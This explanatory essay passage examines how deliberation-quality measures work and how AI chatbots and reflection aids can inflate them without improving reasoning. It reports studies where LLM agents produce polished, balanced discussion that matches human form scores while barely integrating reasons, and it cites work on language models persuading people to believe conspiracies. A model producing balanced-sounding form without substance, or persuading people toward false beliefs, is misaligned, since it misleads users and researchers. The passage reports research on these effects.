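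Queensland was an extreme case. Flechtner reports an average rise of about 0.10 across twelve citizens' assemblies (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.20). By the formula, a rise of 0.10 means the average difference between a pair's two correlations shrank by only 0.05.

Something other than deliberation might explain the rise. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only filled in the survey twice. It rose more in the deliberating group that had spent time on building trust and on mental training. Conformity could also raise the index, if people copied one another on both considerations and preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants answered in private, and that pairs who went on disagreeing also became more consistent. But their analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, so the results may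 not represent the whole group.

The index also doesn't show which way people adjusted. Mara and Tomas could raise their score by bringing their policy rankings closer together, as the Queensland jurors did. They could also keep their rankings and revise what they say about the issue until it justifies those rankings. If their correlation on considerations fell from 0.8 to 0.3, their score would rise from −0.2 to 0.8, even though this would be the kind of rationalisation that Mercier and Sperber describe. Researchers can check for it by reporting the two correlations separately. In a few of the assemblies, Flechtner found that agreement on preferences rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. Because both rose, people probably weren't just inventing reasons for positions they refused to change.

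Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index to work without judgment about which policies or considerations are good. That makes it fair to both sides, but a coherent group can still be wrong. If everyone in Mara's assembly believed that exhaust fumes are harmless and ranked the policies accordingly, the group could score 1. A new member who knew that the fumes are harmful but, for the sake of the shops, ranked the policies as the others did would lower the score.

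The index can also be unfair to people with unusual priorities. The neighbour might agree with the rest of the assembly on 29 of 30 statements and rank the policies very differently because of the thirtieth, which is about asthma. Her correlation with the others would be high on considerations and low on preferences, so every pair that included her would score badly. But her ranking might fit what she cares about better than anyone else's fits what they care about.

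## What happens to the scores when an AI helps people reflect?

To help Mara think about her city centre, an AI system can ask her how someone who opposes the closure might argue, or tell her that disabled drivers need to park near the shops. If she then writes about disabled drivers, a coder gives her a point in both cases, although in the second she may only be repeating what the AI told her.

Many experiments score what people write while they can still use the AI. Measuring what they can do unaided requires scoring something they write later, without it.

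### Prompts beside the text box

In an early experiment, *Help Me Reflect*, Yeo, Lim and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to write a comment on whether violent video games lead to violence among young people. They told three groups to use a button that showed prompts written beforehand by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A fourth group had the same page without the button. The analysis covers 117 people.

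One group saw personas, or short profiles of invented people and their opinions. Marina, for example, was a 16-year-old who played violent games, had never been in trouble and thought the games were harmless. Another group read longer stories that also supplied views. The last group got questions about their own past, such as how their view of the issue had changed as they grew up, and were left to come up with views themselves.

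| | No prompt | Personas | Stories | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument repertoire | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| Distinct themes | 2.55 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Level of justification, 0 to 3 | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Comments covering both sides | 24% | 70% | 54% | 30% |

People who saw personas gave nearly one more argument on average than people who saw no prompt, but the differences in argument repertoire were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Their counts also varied much more (standard deviation 1.90, compared with 0.70), so the personas may have helped some people a lot and others hardly at all.

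The gain in themes is clearer, since both the personas and the questions led people to cover significantly more themes than no prompt did. But only the prompts that supplied views made people significantly more likely to write about both sides. The questions made little difference to whether people did so, probably because they were about the writer's own life and not about people who disagree. A question about how an opponent would argue might have worked better.

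The coding rules partly explain the low justification score among people who got questions. Ten of the 30 people who got questions described personal experiences, compared with one person in the group without prompts. The rules give only 1 point out of 3 to an opinion based on personal experience, so people could lose points by doing what the prompt asked.

The scores for personas have the opposite problem. Marina's profile contains an argument that games are harmless, and a participant could cover the other side just by restating it. The coders counted an argument the same way whether the writer had thought of it or just read it.

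People with prompts also had more to read, so they may have spent longer on the task, which could have given them more to say.

*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) describes an experiment, without AI, in which 100 people had between one and five minutes to comment on a four-day working week. Those with one minute gave fewer arguments and covered fewer themes than those with three, four or five. In a second experiment, with 72 people, four features designed to slow people down made them reflect for longer but may not have improved the quality of their comments. Time could therefore explain some of the gain from an aid, so a good comparison group should spend as long on the issue as people who use the aid.

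A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether prompts work better as images, audio or video. In *Enhancing Deliberativeness*, Yeo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people either personas or stories in one of four formats, with 25 people in each of the eight groups. With personas, people who watched short videos averaged 3.60 arguments, compared with 2.32 for text, 2.56 for images and 2.60 for audio. With stories, the format made no significant difference to the number of arguments, but people who watched videos covered more themes than people who saw images (5.52 versus 3.72).

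In a smaller, earlier study, people preferred to read the personas as text. That format later led to the fewest arguments, so designers can't rely on users' preferences to choose a format that raises the count.

The 2025 experiment had no group without prompts, so it can't show that any of the formats helped. People who read text personas averaged 2.32 arguments, fewer than the 2.72 that people without prompts had averaged a year earlier. The participants were different, so this doesn't show that text personas did harm. Still, the advantage of video over text could come from a useful video, an unhelpful text or both.

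### A bot that adds missing arguments

Some AI tools openly supply arguments. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot that joined online discussions about whether healthcare should use AI (*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*). They surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society to compile a list of arguments. Then they ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five talked for ten minutes.

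In some groups, a language model compared the conversation with the list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes. The bot then picked one of the missing arguments at random and posted it with a short explanation. For example, one post was a question about whether people had considered that AI might be more reliable than doctors, because human limitations don't affect AI. The posts didn't include a request for a reply.

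| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Bot presented as a participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Bot presented as a moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Bot presented as an AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| Bot presented as an AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

The table gives the average number of distinct arguments per group. When Vuk and colleagues counted arguments per person, the bot had a significant effect in both experiments if it appeared as a moderator, but only in the first if it appeared as an ordinary participant. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

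Groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments than groups without it, but the bot had given each group three arguments. It chose only arguments that nobody had made yet, so a participant who took one up would almost certainly add to the group's total. The whole gain could therefore have come from people taking up the bot's arguments. The bot could also have prompted some people to think of further arguments, but the totals don't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could check by recounting without the three arguments the bot introduced in each group.

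Participants noticed the new arguments, but they also rated the discussions worse in some ways that an argument count doesn't measure. In the second experiment, people in most of the groups with a bot rated the discussion as less representative of different views. They also felt that people had less of a chance to take part, although the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly people contributed.

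### Help at the start, at the end or throughout

In Zhi and colleagues' experiment on the contaminated water supply, people could ask a chatbot for whatever they wanted. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and answered questions about the seven documents. It wasn't designed to help people reflect, but the experiment shows how the timing of help affects what people write.

Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned people to have access to the chatbot for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. For example, people with 30 minutes and late access worked alone for 20 minutes and then had the chatbot for 10.

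When people had only 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot at the start gave significantly more arguments than those who got it at the end. People who never had it averaged 3.03 arguments, which wasn't significantly different from either group. The late group had just over three minutes to use the chatbot, and 38% of them described making little or no use of it.

With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The middle two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, and the last column scores people's later recall of the main idea of each of the seven documents.

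| Chatbot available, with 30 minutes | Arguments | Favoured side | Neglected side | Myside bias score | Recall, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.12 | 4.77 | 0.36 | 4.41 | 2.99 |
| First third | 4.56 | 4.18 | 0.39 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 5.25 | 4.34 | 0.92 | 3.42 | 2.56 |

The differences between these four groups in the number of arguments weren't statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that extra time helped some groups more than others. Zhi and colleagues also gave each essay an overall score, which added points for citing and evaluating documents and subtracted points for errors. Among people who got the chatbot late, those with 30 minutes scored 3.91 points higher than those with 10. The difference was 3.01 points for people who never had the chatbot, 1.22 for those who had it throughout, and 0.71 for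 those who had early access.

### Why a lower bias score can mislead

People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes had significantly lower myside bias scores than people who never had it. Only about 0.2 points of this apparent improvement came from giving more arguments on the neglected side, while about 0.9 points came from giving fewer on the side they favoured. People with early access scored 0.62 points lower than those without the chatbot, though that difference wasn't significant, and almost all of it came from giving fewer arguments on the favoured side.

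Late access had a larger effect on arguments for the other side, adding 0.56. To see how this happened, Zhi and colleagues compared each person's draft from just before they got the chatbot with the final essay. Of the 48 people in this group, 15 became less one-sided. Eight of those 15 had written only arguments against the company's offer, and they added about two arguments each in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

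Averaged over all 48 people, those additions come to nearly 0.4 arguments each, about two-thirds of the 0.56. So the better average may depend heavily on the sixth of the group who added arguments the chatbot had just shown them.

After reading the documents, making a decision and writing an essay, one participant asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot listed points on both sides, and the participant added a sentence to the essay listing advantages of accepting, including immediate financial relief and an end to the litigation. The participant later said the aim was to strengthen the argument. The new sentence would inform council members who read the essay, but it doesn't show that the participant gave those advantages any weight.

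Reassurance was also the most common use of the chatbot among people who had 30 minutes and late access to it. About 31% said they used it to confirm arguments they had already formed, while 21% said they used it to organise points for and against.

### Borrowed and independent arguments

Only 4% to 15% of people with access to the chatbot, depending on the group, pasted its text into their essays. But people can adopt an argument without copying its wording, so Zhi and colleagues also checked which arguments in each essay had appeared in the chatbot's replies to the writer.

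The next table compares people who had 30 minutes with people who had 10. It shows how many more arguments the 30-minute group gave, both in total and counting only those the chatbot hadn't mentioned to them.

| Chatbot available | More arguments in total | More arguments the chatbot hadn't mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.09 | 2.10 |
| Last third | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| First third | 0.84 | 0.28 |
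| Throughout | 1.16 | 0.07 |

People who began alone found about two more arguments of their own in the extra 20 minutes. Among those who had the chatbot throughout, almost all the arguments they gained matched something in its replies.

A person's argument can match one the chatbot mentioned without being borrowed from it. When people had 30 minutes and constant access, the chatbot mentioned an average of 6.73 valid arguments. If the documents supported a total of 20, about a third of a person's arguments would match by coincidence even if they ignored the chatbot's replies. The figures for independent arguments are therefore probably too low, especially for the people who used the chatbot most. But coincidence doesn't explain why these people wrote no more arguments than anyone else, despite having seen so many.

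People with constant access to the chatbot may have stopped looking for more information. They opened 2.42 different documents on average while writing, compared with 3.63 for people who never had the chatbot. On a recall test that everyone took without the chatbot, they remembered significantly less than people who had worked alone, which fits this explanation. They were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, getting 34% right compared with 44%, but did about as well on a true-or-false test of the facts.

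None of this was apparent to the participants. Their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

Zhi and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks. Students learned more mathematics from a model's explanations if they had tried the problems first, and writers had more original ideas if they used a model only in the second half of their time. These results suggest that someone in Mara's position might do better to write down her own reasons before asking an AI for more, unless she is in a hurry.

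### A questioning AI before a discussion

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of scoring people while they still had help. In their study, 1,173 Americans each read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting the police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring people on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to work, study or volunteer.

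After rating the policy, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a Gemma chatbot instructed to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences and avoid persuading anyone. Others wrote answers to three questions about what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers then put people from the same condition into 391 groups of three to discuss the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

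The written questions covered the same topics as the chatbot's instructions, so comparing the two comes close to testing whether it helps to have something that responds. But the chatbot could also raise an opposing consideration, and it ended by summing up the person's view. It suggested web searches when people asked it for facts, and people who used the chatbot were more likely to look things up. Any of these differences could have improved the later discussion.

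The table shows how much the groups differed on the Discourse Quality Index, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | All groups | Divided groups | One-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot and writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing and video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The chatbot's advantage over the video was modest but statistically significant, both across all groups and in the divided groups, where members had started on opposite sides. It raised the average message score by 0.23 points, roughly the same as adding one point to every fourth message. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group, compared with the 50% we would expect if the chatbot had no effect.

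None of the index's seven dimensions rose significantly on its own compared with the video. Respect for counterarguments contributed the most, 0.08 of the 0.23-point gain, but the scoring model's ratings of that dimension agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

The chatbot's advantage over writing is less certain than its advantage over the video. When Li and colleagues compared individuals instead of groups, the advantage over writing fell to 0.15 standard deviations and was no longer significant, but the advantage over the video remained significant.

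We can't tell from the table whether reflection with an AI helps only people who are about to meet disagreement. That's plausible, since having just thought about the other side is more useful when someone from that side is present. But only 88 groups were one-sided, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one in divided groups. The topics also differed. More than half of the groups that discussed public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about a sixth of those that discussed facial recognition, so the topic could explain the difference between one-sided and divided groups.

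### Knowing a reason and mentioning it

Li and colleagues describe two people who strongly opposed facial recognition because of privacy. The chatbot told one of them that a supporter might think identifying suspects quickly was worth the trade-off for public safety. In the discussion, this person acknowledged that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but still opposed it. Their messages averaged 7.40 on the index.

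The other person had answered the written questions and scored only 3.80. The messages that Li and colleagues quote from this person's discussion are all about misidentification and police abuse. But in the written answers a few minutes earlier, this person had said that the technology probably helps to find missing people and criminals. Both people knew the main argument on the other side, but Li and colleagues quote only one of them using it in the discussion.

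These two people were chosen as an illustration, so they can't explain the average effect. But they do show that a higher discourse score doesn't necessarily mean someone has more reasons. The chatbot may have made people more willing to mention what they already knew, which would be useful in a discussion but is different from learning to see the other side.

Admitting ignorance is another change that the index can miss. About 42% of the people who wrote alone admitted that they didn't know enough about the policy, compared with 22% of those who talked to the chatbot. This is probably because the written questions asked everyone about it directly. People who admitted it rated their understanding lower, but they didn't have better discussions, and their justifications scored slightly lower.

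### What happened to people's opinions

Written reflection also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, by 0.14 standard deviations. Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict this, but the evidence is weak because this was one of 18 comparisons Li and colleagues made at that stage, and about one of those would be significant by chance. The chatbot group wasn't significantly less extreme than the writers, and the difference between writing and the video disappeared after the discussion.

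People who talked to the chatbot reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the other two groups did, and more empathy with opponents than the writers did. These effects were small (0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations), and only the difference in empathy was still significant after the discussion.

The chatbot had a clearer effect on when people changed their minds. The table shows the average change on the seven-point scale.

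| | During the seven minutes | From start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

About 14% of the people who talked to the chatbot switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral before the discussion began, roughly twice the share among the writers. People who had watched the video changed more during the discussion, and by the end all three groups had changed by about the same amount. The average direction of change didn't differ between the groups either.

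Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. That is reasonable for these three policies, although a chatbot could push some people one way and others the opposite way without changing the averages. The result also means that if the chatbot improved people's final opinions, it did so without moving people further, or in a different direction on average, than a discussion alone.

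### Did anyone's preferences improve?

None of these experiments tested whether people ended up with better preferences. Yeo, Vuk and their colleagues scored comments and discussions. Zhi and colleagues scored the reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting the company's offer, and either decision could earn full marks. Li and colleagues tracked opinions, but they say they don't treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself.

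Two of their participants show how hard it would be to judge reasoning from the scores. Both began by mildly supporting the work requirement for Medicaid, at 5 out of 7. The chatbot asked one how the requirement would work in practice. This person had said that health is what makes people prosperous, and under questioning noticed that the policy seemed circular, because people need to be healthy to work but would have to work to keep their healthcare. This person scored 6.23 in the discussion, and their support fell to 4.

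The other person wrote alone, went into the discussion still asking what the law had been before, and scored 4.50. This person finished at 3. The person with the lower discourse score had moved further, but neither score shows whose final opinion was better. The first person seems to have found a conflict between the policy and one of their beliefs, which is a promising sign.

Researchers have come closer to testing for improvement where beliefs can be true or false. Li and colleagues cite work by Costello and co-authors in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI supplied much of the evidence and reasoning in those conversations. In 2026, Costello and other co-authors published *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

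## How easily can the scores rise without better reasoning?

If Mara knew how coders would score her answer, she could raise her score in a minute without thinking any harder about cars. She could add two objections she had just read, put "on the other hand" in front of them and finish by saying that both sides have a point. This is surface compliance, which means producing the features that raise a score without the thinking those features usually indicate. People can also do it innocently, without knowing that anyone will count their reasons, when they follow a reflection aid's suggestions or want to give a researcher a good answer.

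### Writing more

A longer answer has room for more reasons. In the Electronic Dialogue discussions, better-informed people seem to have made more arguments mostly by writing more. Complexity depends less on length, at least with human scorers. But Suedfeld and colleagues report that complexity scores tend to be higher when people have planned what to say and aren't short of time. An aid that only got people to spend ten quiet minutes on an issue could therefore raise both measures.

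Adjusting for length seems the obvious check. Suppose that people who write without help give one extra reason for every 20 extra words. People who use an aid write 30 more words than people who don't, and give two more reasons. Length alone would predict 1.5 of those reasons, which leaves only 0.5 to attribute to the aid.

Stating a new reason takes words, so if the aid gave people more to say, the adjustment removes part of a real gain. If the aid only made them more willing to type, the unadjusted figure of 2 is too high. Researchers can't tell from the word counts which happened, so they should report both figures.

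A word limit avoids some of this. If everyone has 60 words before and after using the aid, someone who adds a reason may have to shorten or drop another. A limit also keeps knowledgeable people from giving every reason they know, so it suits complexity better than argument repertoire. Olek scored a 5 in 42 words, while Mara scored a 3 in 41.

### Being asked for objections

Most people supply objections when a task asks for them. In a 2005 study by the educational psychologists Michael Nussbaum and CarolAnne Kardash, college students wrote more counterarguments when their instructions asked for them. In *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?*, students who received an elaborated goal for their essays responded more to other standpoints and wrote more persuasively than students who received a general one.

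An instruction can produce this result by leading people to think of new objections or by getting them to write down objections they already knew. Suppose Mara already knew about disabled drivers and delivery vans but mentioned only the shops, because the survey asked for her own view. If an aid then asks her what opponents would say, her opposite-side count rises from 1 to 3 without her learning anything.

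Zhi and colleagues criticise some tests of critical thinking on similar grounds. People who are asked to find the flaw in a piece of reasoning know there is one, so the test can't show whether they would have looked for a flaw unprompted. Similarly, the number of objections people give on request is weak evidence of whether they would consider objections when nobody asks.

The objections can also be weak. Stapleton and Wu (2015), in *Assessing the quality of arguments in students' persuasive writing*, had 125 high school students in Hong Kong write essays to a pattern of claims, counterarguments and rebuttals. They picked out six essays that followed the pattern especially well, and asked 46 doctoral students to rate the 20 most common reasons across all the essays. By these ratings, the six essays still showed several kinds of weak reasoning.

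Six hand-picked essays are enough to show that a student can follow the pattern well without reasoning well. They can't show how often good structure and weak reasons go together, and essays with worse structure might have had even weaker reasons.

Crossley, Tian and Wan, in *Argumentation features and essay quality*, found that in most cases the mere presence of features such as claims and data didn't predict people's ratings of persuasive essays. Measures of argument structure did predict essay quality very well in the study of students' goals, but those measures came from the structure of students' strategies, which involves more than whether a feature is present. Ratings of writing are also an imperfect standard for reasoning, since a rater may be responding to grammar or style.

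The best check is a comparison group that gets the same instructions without the aid. In Li and colleagues' study, the chatbot's advantage over written questions on the same topics was less certain than its advantage over an unrelated video. Researchers can also ask everyone directly for both sides before the aid appears, as in the original argument repertoire procedure. Mara's first answer would then have included the drivers and the vans, and her count wouldn't have risen just because the aid prompted her to mention them.

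### Phrases that sound balanced

Suedfeld and colleagues explain that human coders treat "on the other hand" only as a hint to look for a second legitimate perspective, which gives some protection against empty phrases.

The University of British Columbia's guidelines contain several passages that sound more complex than they are. In one, the writer says people do something because they are lonely, not because they are warm-hearted. This doesn't count as differentiation, because the writer mentions warmth only to reject it. Another, about infatuation, ends with a sentence so polished that some trainees give the whole paragraph a 4 or more. The official score is 3, because the last sentence doesn't connect anything.

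Scores can rise without better reasoning more easily at the bottom of the scale. One practice paragraph is a one-sided statement about the importance of some work, but it gets a 2 because the phrase "among other things" suggests that the writer knows of alternatives. Another gets a 2 for saying that something "may well" replace something else. These scores are reasonable if the writers chose the words themselves, but less reasonable if a chatbot suggested the words or the writers picked them up from its replies.

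Such small differences matter because many survey answers are likely to score 1 or 2. Suppose 100 people write answers that deserve a 1. If 40 of them adopt the phrase "among other things" from an aid and score 2 as a result, the average rises from 1.0 to 1.4 even though no one has considered an alternative. Wording can raise scores even more easily when automated scorers work from lists of phrases.

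A researcher can expose this by asking a follow-up question, such as "What other things?" or, if someone wrote "it depends", "What does it depend on?" Someone who had alternatives in mind can name one. If two groups have equal scores but most people in one can answer and most in the other can't, the groups differ in a way the scores didn't measure. The researcher should save these questions until everyone has finished writing, because they also prompt people to think.

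### Writing for an audience

People may also try to look balanced because they expect someone to judge them. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people who expected to justify themselves to someone with known political views moved their stated positions towards that person's, but their thinking didn't become more complex. People who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions and thought in more complex ways.

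*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this with 325 participants. The topics were affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants expected no discussion. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group learned that the other person was liberal, some learned that the person was conservative, and some learned nothing about the person's views.

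The researchers also had half the participants list their thoughts about each issue before stating their position, while the other half stated their position first. The table shows the average complexity of the thoughts.

| Expected conversation partner | Thoughts before position | Position before thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
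| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a stranger with unknown views raised complexity by about half a point among people who hadn't yet stated a position, but lowered it by a quarter of a point among those who had. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people who are still free to choose a position prepare for objections from any side, while those who have stated one put the same effort into defending it.

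The half-point rise came with almost no change in people's positions. On a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, those who expected a stranger averaged 4.68, compared with 4.80 for those who expected nobody. Both groups also averaged 2.53 thoughts per issue, counting liberal and conservative thoughts together, but those who expected a stranger had slightly more conservative thoughts and slightly fewer liberal ones. Most participants leaned liberal, so a conservative thought often served as a qualification, and qualifications raise the score.

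This was probably only partly surface compliance. The researchers told all participants that their thought lists were confidential, that another institution would analyse them, and that the conversation partner would see only their answers on the attitude scales. People who wrote more complex thoughts in a list their partner would never see were probably doing some real preparation, though they may not have believed the promise of confidentiality. Among people expecting to talk with a stranger, those who were more socially anxious wrote more complex thoughts, which suggests that worry about the impression they would make played a part. This result is weak, because most of the study's predictions about personality failed.

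People also prepare for a conversation to have a defence ready, and they can anticipate every objection to a position without asking whether it is right. The study of Robert's grades showed that the same pressure can lead people to find a use for irrelevant facts.

A later attempt to produce the effect failed. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Students who expected to explain themselves to someone with unknown views didn't give significantly more complex answers than the others (p = .324). They were also more likely to drop out, so the people who stayed in the two groups may have differed from the start. Perhaps many students had already committed themselves on such familiar issues, in which case Tetlock and colleagues'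 results would lead us to expect no rise.

These experiments suggest that in studies of reflection aids, part of a chatbot's effect could come from the feeling of having an audience if the comparison group types into an empty box. A neutral chatbot that asks Mara to explain herself is rather like a stranger whose views she doesn't know. To check, researchers could tell both groups that someone will read their answers, or tell both that nobody will. They should also keep the order of the questions the same. Among people who expected a stranger, scores differed by 0.66 points depending on whether they listed their thoughts before or after stating a position, which is larger than the effect of the audience itself.

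### Repeating what the AI has just supplied

An AI system can raise the scores in all these ways at once, because it asks for objections, supplies them and phrases them well. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who had access to the chatbot for the whole 30 minutes gained almost no arguments that it hadn't mentioned.

Suppose Mara asks a chatbot how to improve her survey answer. It tells her that disabled drivers need to park near the shops and that deliveries would take longer, and it recommends a balanced ending. She keeps her original five sentences and adds three:

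> I think the council should close the city centre to private cars. The air would be cleaner. Children could cross the street safely. Buses would run on time. Shops in the centre could lose customers who drive in from the suburbs. Disabled drivers need to park near the shops. Deliveries would take longer. There are strong arguments on both sides, and the council should find the right balance between them.

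| | Original | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Own-side reasons | 3 | 3 |
| Opposite-side reasons | 1 | 3 |
| Argument repertoire | 4 | 6 |
| Myside bias score | 2 | 0 |
| Integrative complexity | 3 | 3, or 4 from a generous coder |

Her argument repertoire is now 50% larger, and her myside bias score is the best possible. She needed only 29 more words, 12 of them for the two objections.

The complexity score is harder to inflate, because *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* gives no more than a 3 for additional objections unless the writer connects them. Mara's last sentence mentions a balance but doesn't say what the council would have to give up or why the two sides conflict, so it would fit just as well in a paragraph about school uniforms.

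A better template might fool the coder. In Tetlock and colleagues' example of a 5, the writer understands why people disagree about capital punishment, because victims and criminals see it differently, and then says when the death penalty would be justified. Mara could replace her last sentence with "I can see why people disagree, because a parent and a shopkeeper will look at this differently." This at least implies a connection, so it could earn a 4. If she also asked the chatbot to add the conditions under which she would accept a closure, she might get a 5.

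Mara's preference may not have changed with the additions. She may still want the centre closed every day, be 90% sure of it, think mainly of the children and give no weight to deliveries. If she had instead spent a week talking to an uncle with a wheelchair and a friend who drives a van, she could have written the same eight sentences, and a coder would have to give them the same scores.

The researcher could tell the two Maras apart by asking how much each reason matters to her, from 0 to 10, and whether she would feel differently if the council kept twenty parking spaces for disabled drivers. The Mara who talked to her uncle can say whether twenty is enough. The other may rate the objection 5 out of 10 because she has just written it down, but she will find it harder to say what would answer it. Asking what would remove an objection is therefore more useful than asking only for a rating.

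### Can good form come apart from integrated reasoning?

Answering this question requires measuring both the form of a discussion and how people's considerations fit with their preferences. Flechtner did so with groups of five AI agents instead of people. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 Exp. Flechtner tested eleven configurations, including two that mixed models from different families, and ran some models both with and without extended reasoning.

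Each group dealt with a topic from one of twelve real citizens' assemblies. In two of the three conditions, the agents rated considerations and ranked policies, discussed the topic for two rounds, then answered the same questions again. One of these conditions gave them only a brief instruction to deliberate, while the other gave a longer one that told them to be respectful, give reasons, think of the common good and engage with others' arguments. In the third condition, the agents answered the questions twice without any discussion. Running every combination five times gave 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

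| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Spread of views beforehand | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in the spread of views | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The discourse score covers both kinds of discussion, while the other figures for the agents are from groups with the longer instruction. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same benchmark, reports in its abstract that the discourse scores were statistically indistinguishable from human ones. The agents justified their views, acknowledged one another and were hardly ever rude. But their gain on the Deliberative Reason Index was less than a third of the human gain. With only the brief instruction, the agents' gain wasn't reliably different from zero.

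The results also varied by topic. The index rose most, by about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, where people's values conflict more. The comparison covered only twelve topics, and the results for single topics weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The gap between agents and people is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The agents' figure is a gain over groups that didn't talk, while the human figure is a before-and-after change. The human discourse score comes from a European event called Europolis and the other human figures from the twelve assemblies, so the table doesn't show that any one human group did well on both.

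The five agents may also have gained little because they agreed from the start about how considerations bear on policies. Their views initially varied only about a third as much as people's did, and Flechtner suggests that they already shared the understanding that people have to build by talking. In the transcripts, they mostly elaborated on a common position and seldom defended incompatible ones. If they did already agree, their polite discussion was unnecessary rather than a failed attempt to reason.

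Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 runs by giving the agents different outlooks, drawn from real assembly members' answers. These agents started further apart than people do, but the index still didn't rise. They came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies. Flechtner reads this as the agents adjusting their considerations to match their preferences, which is hard to accept because a better match should have raised the index. Still, the pilot is evidence against the idea that similar starting points were the only problem, at least for the two models and three topics it covered.

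These results are only indirect evidence about people. Language models have learned from a great deal of courteous, well-organised text, and developers train them to be helpful, so they produce balanced prose very easily. A person who praises an opponent's argument in front of others gives something up, which makes the praise more informative than a model's. People, unlike models, also have to live with the policies they rank. The results may not describe today's systems either, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

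Studies of human deliberation that Flechtner cites provide more direct evidence. They found that well-run, respectful discussions didn't always improve participants' understanding. The results for AI agents are also a reason for caution about text that people write with a model's help. If the balanced form comes from the model, a high score for form may reflect the model's default behavior, whatever the person was thinking.

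### When a borrowed reason becomes one's own

Some prompted or borrowed reasons should still count. Mara probably read that traffic makes buses late, or heard it from a neighbour, and nobody would deny her credit for it. A reason counts towards argument repertoire only if people already give it in public, so the measure practically requires borrowing. If Mara learns about disabled drivers from a chatbot and remembers them at the council meeting, she knows something she didn't know before.

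Instructions about form can also lead to real learning. In *Effects of Persuasion and Discussion Goals On Writing*, Klein and Ehrhardt (2015) had 73 pupils in grades 5 to 7 write persuasive texts about animals that are hard to classify. They randomly assigned the pupils to one of three sets of prompts. One set gave only the goal of persuading the reader, another added prompts about content, and another added prompts about rhetoric. The rhetorical prompts led to better texts with a greater variety of argumentative moves, and they increased the pupils' knowledge of classification.

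The pupils' knowledge grew, which suggests they weren't just writing arguments without thinking about them. To argue about whether an animal is a mammal, a pupil probably has to find out what mammals are. But the experiment was small, and its question has a right answer that a pupil can learn. Someone who writes down an objection to closing a city centre may not learn how much weight to give that objection.

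The thoughts people produce for someone else can also affect what they say they want. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people who knew their partner's politics moved towards that person's views only if they had listed their thoughts first. Those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49 on the seven-point scale and those expecting a conservative 4.37, compared with 4.80 for people expecting nobody. Adjusting for the listed thoughts reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. People seem to have partly persuaded themselves, rather than just saying what their partner wanted to hear.

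That means the thoughts are not just for show, but it is hardly proof of improvement, because the same exercise moved people left or right depending on whom they expected to meet. People can come to believe a reason they borrowed and still end up with a worse view.

### Separating real gains from apparent ones

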